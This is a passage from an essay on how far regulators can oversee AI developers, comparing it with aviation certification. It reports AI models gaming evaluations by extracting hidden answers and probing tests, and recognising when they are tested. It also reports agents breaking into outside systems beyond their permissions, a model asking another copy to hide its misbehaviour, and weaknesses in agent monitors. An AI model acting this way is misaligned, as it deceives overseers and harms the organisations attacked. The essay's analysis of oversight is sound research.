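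Interviews about AI in aviation suggest that developers can lack knowledge too. For *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten specialists in aviation safety or AI. Some said that AI designers from other industries do not realise how much rare cases matter in aviation, and neglect them until a regulator raises the point. The study is small and does not cover the companies that train the largest models, but it suggests that a regulator may be more familiar than the developer with the setting where people will use the machine.

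### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The measurement was difficult because Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. On others, it put code into its trial submissions to find out about the hidden tests it had to pass. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same harness.

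A little algebra shows why the scoring matters so much. Suppose that on tasks of a given length a model solves a share *h* honestly and cheats on a share *c*. What the evaluator wants to know is how often it would succeed without cheating, which is

*h* + *pc*,

where *p* is the share of the cheated tasks that it could have solved honestly. Nobody observes *p*. Each way of scoring the cheating assumes a value for it. The example in the table is invented: out of ten attempts, the model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three.

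| Cheating counts as | Value of *p* this assumes | Success rate in the example | Estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | 30% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Nothing, because testers discard the attempt | The success rate on the other attempts | 50% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Success | 1 | 70% | Over 270 hours |

The highest figure in the table, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. The interval is so wide partly because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks.

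METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. The FAA similarly relies on the record of earlier aircraft because its tests cannot give a conclusive answer.

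Little of this knowledge was tacit. The evaluators found the cheating themselves and could define it. Applying the definition to a particular shortcut takes judgement, but any good programmer who read the record could join the argument. Outsiders normally lack access, but OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning (the text it produces while working on a problem) and information about incidents inside the company. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its harness, which was an attempt to write down some elicitation know-how.

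This access came with a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what the evaluators published. They say they changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. In Collins's terms, this was concealed knowledge, since the company decided who could see it.

### Two settings that changed a score

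ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the controls and the goal by trial and error, and scores higher by using fewer moves. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two staff members describe being puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent.

The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the reasoning was kept and long records were summarised instead of cut. The average human tester scored an estimated 48 percent.

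OpenAI had some relevant experience, having previously traced surprisingly low scores on a public test to a generic harness that dropped the reasoning. But outsiders also helped with the diagnosis. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff at ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from two earlier models. OpenAI credits their analysis with inspiring its own.

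OpenAI offered both settings to customers and used them in its own products, so they were not secret. The foundation had chosen a plain harness because it thought this made comparisons between companies fairer. It did not know how much the settings mattered to this model on this test. Collins would call this mismatched salience, as when the Glasgow physicists missed the importance of the short suspension. Once OpenAI had explained the effect, anyone could use it.

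The gap remained large for OpenAI's next major model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9 percent on a harness that used OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory. At a low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5 and 98 percent.

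ARC Prize says the standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the other measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. A regulator can't tell from a score alone which of these measurements is relevant. One who wants to know what a determined user could do with Astra needs the second, because the first would badly underestimate the model.

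The foundation ran both tests itself and documented both methods publicly, but it could not read the reasoning that OpenAI's system carried from one move to the next. It could use OpenAI's know-how without fully understanding it, much as a laboratory can buy a DNA-copying machine even if nobody there has exceptional manual skill at the bench.

Outsiders can also be skilled at elicitation. Strands Agents, which publishes software for building AI agents, claims that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the harness also let the model run commands and work with files, so the score measures the model and its tools together. If the claim is even roughly right, people who had no part in training the model got far more out of it than the standard test did.

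Collins suggests that scientists report how hard a result was to get. If testers did the same by reporting how many harnesses they tried, a low score would be more informative.

### Faulty exam questions

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. Three experts screened each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

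That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. OpenAI had picked problems that models failed, so the proportion of faulty problems may be different in the rest of the set. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Overly strict tests understate a model's ability and problems seen in training overstate it, and a single score can contain both errors.

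OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro to replace an older coding test, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the newer test's tasks were broken too. The company noted that such flaws can distort decisions about both safety and research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

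This looks like a case of the experimenter's regress, since testers need good questions to judge a model but needed strong models to discover that the questions were bad. Testers can avoid this circularity because many people outside AI companies have the programming skill to read a rejected answer and see whether it works.

| Test | What took skill or experience | What outsiders could not see | What anyone can now use |
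|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Spotting cheating and deciding how to count it | Raw reasoning and incidents inside OpenAI, except under an agreement | The definition of cheating and the three estimates |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Seeing that lost reasoning explained low scores | The reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves | The settings and the foundation's testing code |
| SWE-bench | Telling a faulty question from a wrong answer | Much of what the models had seen in training | The findings of the audits |

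Premise 1 therefore holds for AI at least as firmly as for jet engines. These cases give less support to Premise 2, because most of the skill they required belongs to experienced testers and programmers, including those who have never trained a large model. However, all three cases became public because somebody managed to put the problem into words, so this evidence is biased against finding knowledge that stays tacit.

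### What a developer's closeness is worth

Boeing's engineers chose the position of every strap in the 737's fuselage, but the developers of a language model do not individually choose the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what it does. They choose the model's data, size and training method, and training sets the weights. Nobody can yet read from the weights everything a model will do. Although developers are close to the process that produced the model, they have to test it to find out how it behaves, as outsiders do.

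In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) discuss systems that search for mathematical proofs, which are an extreme case. A trained network proposes steps and a separate program checks the result. The check is exact, but it does not explain why the network tried one path rather than another. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the tacit part of the work has moved into the network's weights. The paper also promotes their own commercial memory system, but this conclusion does not depend on it.

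If they are right, Premise 2 requires some knowledge that no human has. A regulator who delegates to an AI developer relies on people who have more experience with the model but may not understand it the way an engineer understands a wing.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a jet engine, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars also behaved differently under test, with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that software, so somebody at the company knew about it. A model could acquire similar behaviour in training without its developers intending it or knowing about it.

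The earlier calculation for flight-hours shows how much harm this could do. To rule out a fault that occurs in a share *λ* of uses, testers need about 3/*λ* runs without seeing it. Suppose the model recognises a share *d* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining runs are informative, so testers need about

3/((1 − *d*)*λ*).

For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses, 30,000 clean runs are enough if the model never recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of them, testers need 150,000. If it recognises all of them, no number of runs will do. (The 80 percent comes from research that Tony Rost cites in a 2026 paper on AI governance. Recognising a test is also not the same as behaving better because of it, so the calculation describes a bad case.)

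Test awareness also makes good results harder to interpret. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved much less, the evaluators might worry more, since it could have learned to avoid detection. They think nobody can tell from the usual pre-release tests whether such a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour, because that takes deep access to the company's internal systems. For AI, then, part of the closeness that Premise 3 says regulators lack is permission to examine those systems.

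### Cheap tests and short histories

AI evaluators have one large advantage over the FAA, which is that they can run the same model the public uses as often as they can afford. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 testing Astra at its highest setting on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, whereas it would be impractical for an aviation regulator to crash an airliner to learn how it fails. Outside evaluators can become familiar with a model by using it, as Collins's physicists did with their apparatus.

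Outside evaluators can also compare companies. METR could tell that Sol cheated unusually often because it had tested other developers' models on the same harness. FDA reviewers have a similar advantage over any single drug company. When an evaluator needs experience using the product, premise 3 is therefore weaker for AI than for aircraft. It is stronger when the evaluator needs to know how a company trained a model or what the model did inside the company.

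The rapid pace of software change favors developers over outside evaluators. Aviation has a long service history because airliners change slowly. One of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees said that a manufacturer may research and test an aircraft component for five years and then leave it alone, whereas software gets a new version the next day. A regulator feared having no time to assess how one version performed in real life before the next arrived. Another interviewee pointed out that every round of training can create new hazards.

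Evaluators still rely on earlier assessments when they can. When METR assessed an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it started from its finding that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was testing for. It then judged that the new model was such an improvement, with no changes to its architecture or training incentives that mattered for those risks. The FAA treats a new version of an old airliner the same way, and the 737 MAX exposed a weakness of this approach, which is that the developer gains if others think the change is small.

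People also gain experience with a widely used model very quickly, even if it is on the market for only a few months. But most records of that experience belong to the developer.

### Who noticed first

Developers work closely with their own models but are not always the first to learn what those models have done. In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and some days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published a technical report on the episode in August.

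Hugging Face noticed the damage before OpenAI noticed what had caused it. The comparison is not quite fair, because Hugging Face had been attacked and so had every reason to look, and it did not have OpenAI's records. Still, those records did not help OpenAI until it examined them. Similarly, the FAA's engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after a crash.

OpenAI later turned part of what it learned from the incident into a test that others could imitate. The test measures how often a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement is large, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and it built the test around an accident that had already happened. Outsiders could try variations that Astra's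 developers had not thought of.

### Whether overseers run out of expertise

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that more access will not be enough. He lists six reasons why overseers may be unable to see what they are overseeing:

- A company keeps a simple system secret, like the program that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend.
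- There are too many systems to review. The FDA has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI.
- Technical committees turn legal terms such as "fairness" into specifications, and the original meaning gets lost.
- There is nothing physical to measure. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but nobody can count a model's abilities.
- The system recognises an evaluation and adapts to it.
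- The company sets the standard, runs the test and interprets the result.

Rost thinks disclosure solves the problem of plain secrecy but fails when a system adapts to being tested or a company judges itself. He adds that AI governance depends on interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with developers, and that this expertise "starts to run out" as systems become more capable than the people overseeing them.

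As evidence, he scored several existing arrangements on six criteria, such as accountability and the power to correct a system. He rated three criteria as strained or failing for the sentencing programs, one for the FDA, three for the European Union's AI Act, four for Britain's AI Security Institute and all six for AI companies' voluntary commitments. He ordered the arrangements by how far the AI systems outstrip their overseers, so the trend seems to support him.

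However, all the ratings are one analyst's judgements, and Rost calls three borderline. If the voluntary commitments are excluded, there is hardly any trend. He acknowledges that the arrangements for the most capable systems are the newest and weakest, which could explain the pattern equally well. He offers the results as hypotheses for other raters to test.

His use of Collins and Evans's term also has a problem. The developers of a more capable model may not understand it well enough themselves, but they are no harder to talk to. An evaluator could therefore follow everything they said and still not know whether the model was safe. Neither training regulators better nor delegating to the company would solve this serious problem.

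An evaluator can sometimes judge a system more capable than itself. A simple program, for example, can check a proof that no person could have found. Disclosure also helps with models that recognise tests. METR thinks it matters that OpenAI does not train its models against their own written reasoning, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions. As long as the reasoning remains honest, an evaluator who can read it has a good chance of catching a model that is gaming a test.

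Rost acknowledges that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works. Frances Kelsey used this power when she refused to approve thalidomide.

### Whether language models can hold tacit knowledge

An evaluator who lacks the time or experience to judge a model might ask another model for help. How much that model could help depends partly on whether language models can acquire tacit knowledge. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, doubt that models can acquire the most important kind. They argue that new scientific knowledge forms in conversation within small groups of experts, who write it down only later. Models learn mainly from writing, so they miss these early conversations.

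Their example is a paper that rejected the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. Collins sent it to physicists in the field. One said its author clearly knew how to write a scientific paper, but they all decided not to pursue it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and the style seemed wrong. Collins and Thorne think physicists learn to make such judgements by spending years among other physicists, and that statistics about published text are a poor substitute.

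Collins and Thorne also ran a small experiment in April 2025. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for the one with a car instead of a goat. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining box. Collins and Thorne asked what survivors of an apocalypse should do in this game. All 20 models they tried recommended switching. They also received 14 replies from people and rejected four as unsuitable. The other ten all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

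The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers had explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, which gave them more reason to look for what was new in the second version. Even so, the difference was large, with ten of the 14 people getting the puzzle right and none of the 20 models. Collins and Thorne expected models to get it right within a year or two, once people had written about it, and they would not count this as better reasoning. That makes their theory hard to test with puzzles, because they can attribute any later success to human writing.

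Collins and Thorne also make the broader claim that models fail as soon as a question has no discussion behind it in the written record. This now looks too strong, because GPT-6 Astra solved unfamiliar games that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish. However, Collins and Thorne accept that machines can contribute in fields with fixed rules, and the foundation describes its games as closed and predictable. Their view may therefore still hold for judgements that depend on a community, such as which paper deserves attention.

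The philosopher Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. His definition concerns structures inside a system that cause and explain what it does. A model could have tacit knowledge in that sense and still lack the knowledge that Collins thinks people can get only by living in a community.

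### What AI help could do for an evaluator

Collins and Thorne accept that language models are becoming better librarians than people. This alone could help a regulator. The FAA's staff had to skim hundreds of thousands of drawings, whereas a model could read every one and list what had changed since the last version. It could also search thousands of test records for signs of cheating. But it could not have found the redesign of MCAS in Boeing's certification documents, because Boeing had not included it.

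The choice of reading matters too. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes how researchers gave a model ten papers from an online archive of fringe physics. When asked about gravitational waves, the model answered as fluently as a professional that detectors had found real signals, but it explained them in the fringe papers' terms. The standard version of ChatGPT agreed with a human expert. An assistant that learned about a new AI model mainly from its developer's documents might similarly adopt the developer's view, and an evaluator who is not close to the technology might not notice.

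AI help could even widen the gap between developers and outside evaluators. Collins and Thorne treat emails and messages between colleagues who know each other as part of the conversation in which knowledge forms. A developer can let its models read internal messages, code and records of failed runs, while an outside evaluator's AI assistant can use only what the company releases.

Evaluators also have to ask whether they can trust the assistant. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by a model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Using an assistant from a different company than the one under review would be prudent. Evaluators can also plant known faults in a set of records and count how many the assistant finds. This takes no experience of training models, but evaluators can plant only the kinds of fault they already know about.

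## Ways to oversee AI developers who know more than the overseer

To learn about unfamiliar kinds of fault, an overseer has to learn from people who have encountered them, most of whom work for AI developers. Governments, companies and researchers have tried several ways of getting that knowledge from developers or managing without it. They disagree, mostly without saying so, about which of Downer's premises is true.

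### Making developers tell

In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only some time later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that companies admitted after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Australian officials could have acted on a single sentence naming the portal and the date, without knowing how OpenAI trains its models. Boeing could have told the FAA about its test pilot's slow response just as easily.

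A law requiring developers to tell a system's owner within a fixed number of days after an agent enters it would close most of this gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report certain serious incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days, but it does not require them to tell a foreign government whose website an agent has entered. Developers can also report only what they have noticed. OpenAI took days to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the law would also need to require developers to check their records.

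The European Union has broader powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make developers of general-purpose AI models hand over documents and answer questions. It can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. By the end of 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only a few months, too short a time to judge them by results.

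Powers like these deal with concealed knowledge, so they make Premise 3 false wherever only secrecy keeps a regulator from understanding a system. They help less with what Collins calls mismatched salience, because officials have to know what to ask for. An official who had never heard that a test harness can delete a model's reasoning would not think to ask which harness produced a score.

Officials also have to understand the answers. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, write that the national authorities under the EU's AI Act have limited or no technical expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country. They base this on their own work with companies and regulators, not on a survey, and the European Commission, rather than the national authorities, supervises general-purpose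 models. But their example shows why the expertise matters. A system that detects objects with 99 percent accuracy may be good enough for a security camera but unacceptable in a self-driving car that has to avoid pedestrians, so an authority cannot judge the system from that figure alone.

### Governments that test models themselves

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its own staff test AI models, which directly challenges Premise 3. The institute has hired people who used to build them, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, about as many as the FAA had for certifying new airliners in 1992, though it has far more kinds of risk to study.

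FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes how the UK AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart ran their first joint test in late 2024, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model did worse than human experts on biology questions, but in some cases did better than them once the testers gave it bioinformatic tools. It completed 36 percent of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, and the testers got it to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented. The model is long obsolete, but these government testers knew enough about elicitation to discover that a plain test understated what it could do.

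In December 2025 the British institute reported that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tried. Such testing gives officials hands-on knowledge of how models behave. They learn much less from it about how a company trained a model or uses it internally, and the institute has no legal power to find out. Companies give it access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

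*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines which audits of advanced AI a government should carry out itself. It compares nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, in fields such as airliners, medical software and the computer security of nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and a company's claims were expensive to check. Where these conditions applied less, efficiency mattered more and private auditors had a larger role.

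Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision could handle most tests that need only the ordinary interface, along with audits of a company's management and security. A jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, an estimate they call rough.

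Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study describes how governments divide the work and does not measure whether the division is effective. They class the certification of airliners as a regime in which public bodies are heavily involved at every step, from designing the audit to judging the evidence. Yet designees did most of the work of certifying the 747-400, so a regime classed as public can still rely largely on the manufacturer's engineers. Their advice that governments build expertise by doing audits is more persuasive, because the FAA seems to have lost the ability to analyse brakes after it stopped analysing them.

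### Auditors whom the developer hires

Companies already pay private firms to audit their accounts, and they could do the same for safety. In September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House that committed them to using independent external auditors, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The accord is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what auditors see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

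Lawmakers in Illinois (SB 315) and California (AB 1405 and SB 813) have considered bills on outside auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813 originally proposed that the state license private bodies to certify developers, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. This idea resembles the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, and licensed private regulators compete for companies' business.

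This approach accepts Downer's first conclusion, that the regulator must delegate, but rejects the idea that it must delegate to the developer's own staff. Developers may, however, choose lenient auditors. Stein and colleagues cite good experimental evidence on this from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these firms tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and other economists randomly selected some factories to get auditors who were assigned by lot, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

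Any competent technician could repeat a smokestack reading, however. Checking an AI auditor's work requires someone with the same access to the company.

METR's work at Anthropic in late 2026 shows how useful access to a developer's internal information and staff can be. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. METR had also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

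Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. That may well be true, but readers who cannot check METR's work have to decide whether to trust METR, so they face the problem of Premise 4 themselves.

In a 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR said it had obtained non-public evidence from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. In an interview, an employee can mention something the reviewers did not know to ask about, while documents and written answers mostly cover what the reviewers asked for.

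### Evaluators who move in

An embedded evaluator goes further by working inside the company for weeks or months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. Their plan accepts Premise 2, that good judgement needs closeness, but challenges Premise 3 by giving outsiders that closeness. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that many risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, which tests through an external interface cannot reveal. The paper recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

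Evaluators have started work, but their terms differ widely. On 15 October Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so Anthropic appears to have made concessions. It still grants other evaluators much less. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

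On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and Transluce have published many of their terms, which the table compares with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Under way since October 2026 | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
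| Access | Internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
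| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can publicly object | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's terms give evaluators much less access than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable", though it expects a fuller assessment in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI has retreated from Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves both the members of the teams and the staff they speak to. OpenAI replies that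 no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Some of the limits affect the knowledge that embedding is supposed to transfer. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. Collins and Thorne think new knowledge forms in this kind of conversation, before anyone writes it up.

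Apollo also cannot publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents rumours from becoming findings. But a company can confirm a fact about a training run much more easily than it can confirm an engineer's feeling that something about it was odd, and the feeling may be the useful part. Apollo does have the right to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

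A six-week stay may be long enough. The Glasgow physicists needed only three weeks with the Russians, though they were learning a single procedure. Transluce has sensibly chosen a narrow subject too, the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception in its models after training.

In a trial from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each had one researcher at OpenAI with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI's own engineers had missed these faults, which the two outsiders found in three weeks. OpenAI said it had since fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The company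 received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary.

The number of evaluators also limits oversight. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. FAA staff skimmed Lockheed's drawings because they had too many to review, so evaluators with an employee's access may still have more than they can read.

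### Embedded evaluators and aviation designees

Embedded evaluators and aviation designees both work inside the company they assess. The FAA deputises insiders who already know the technology but may not be independent, whereas embedded evaluators are independent outsiders who have to learn it.

A designee's employer can threaten her pay and promotion. METR's evaluators don't work for the companies whose models they evaluate, and METR accepts no payment from AI companies for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, although the companies provide access to models and free use of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists METR's funders as individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. But a company can withhold access from METR. No American law requires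 a developer to invite evaluators back after a harsh report, and losing access could do considerable harm to an organisation whose reputation rests on inside knowledge.

Evaluators may also come to see things as their hosts do, which is the cultural capture that Kwak described. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervisory failures, and he found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks.

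Bank examiners have legal authority, and designees have some too, because a manufacturer needs findings of compliance before it can sell an aircraft. An embedded evaluator can only write a report, so there is less reason to corrupt an evaluator than a designee, but the evaluator is also easier to ignore. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in decisions about development.

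AI companies select the organisations that evaluate them, much as Boeing has selected its own designees since 2009. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter meant to limit the conflicts of interest that this creates. They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and to accept no payment that depends on their findings.

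Anthropic's first choice does not meet the condition about other business. It named the consulting company Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group, and will pay for Accenture's work directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture is far too large to depend on one client, and it knows how businesses use AI, which METR may not. Still, a firm that sells services with a developer has a reason not to embarrass it.

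Even independent evaluators need insiders who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. One of the two said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, OpenAI has the same problem that reviewers of the 737 MAX noticed among Boeing's designees.

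### Evaluators' own mistakes

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests the company believed were sealed off, and had then broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had run tests with Irregular, an outside AI security firm, and the test environments were misconfigured. Both companies had relevant expertise. People who test dangerous abilities can cause harm themselves, so somebody has to oversee the tests as well as the models.

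Investigators can also run out of time. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site at OpenAI. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

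The researchers deserve credit for disclosing this, but a government should not count on every evaluator being so frank. It could have two teams examine the same system separately and compare their findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter similarly asks companies for several evaluators with different expertise who are free to publish their disagreements.

### Making the developer argue its case

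A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer has to write it, and the overseer then looks for flaws. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. OpenAI was using safety cases for AI by September 2026.

Safety cases assume that the developer knows its system best, but that a critic can judge the developer's argument without knowing the system equally well. Frances Kelsey did not need to know thalidomide as well as its developer did to judge that the evidence for it was too weak. Having to spell out an argument may also lead a developer to mention things it had not realised outsiders didn't know, but it cannot bring out knowledge the developer is unaware of having.

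Anthropic's risk reports work in much the same way. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 report on AI doing AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, given the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. A good social scientist with no experience of training models could have made those criticisms. METR also thought the argument had neglected the chance that AI would substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Its later finding that AI was helping Anthropic to move twice as fast suggests that this was a serious omission.

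At OpenAI, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies a similar method to the danger that models will secretly undermine their developers' controls. Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not encourage such subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while working inside the company.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

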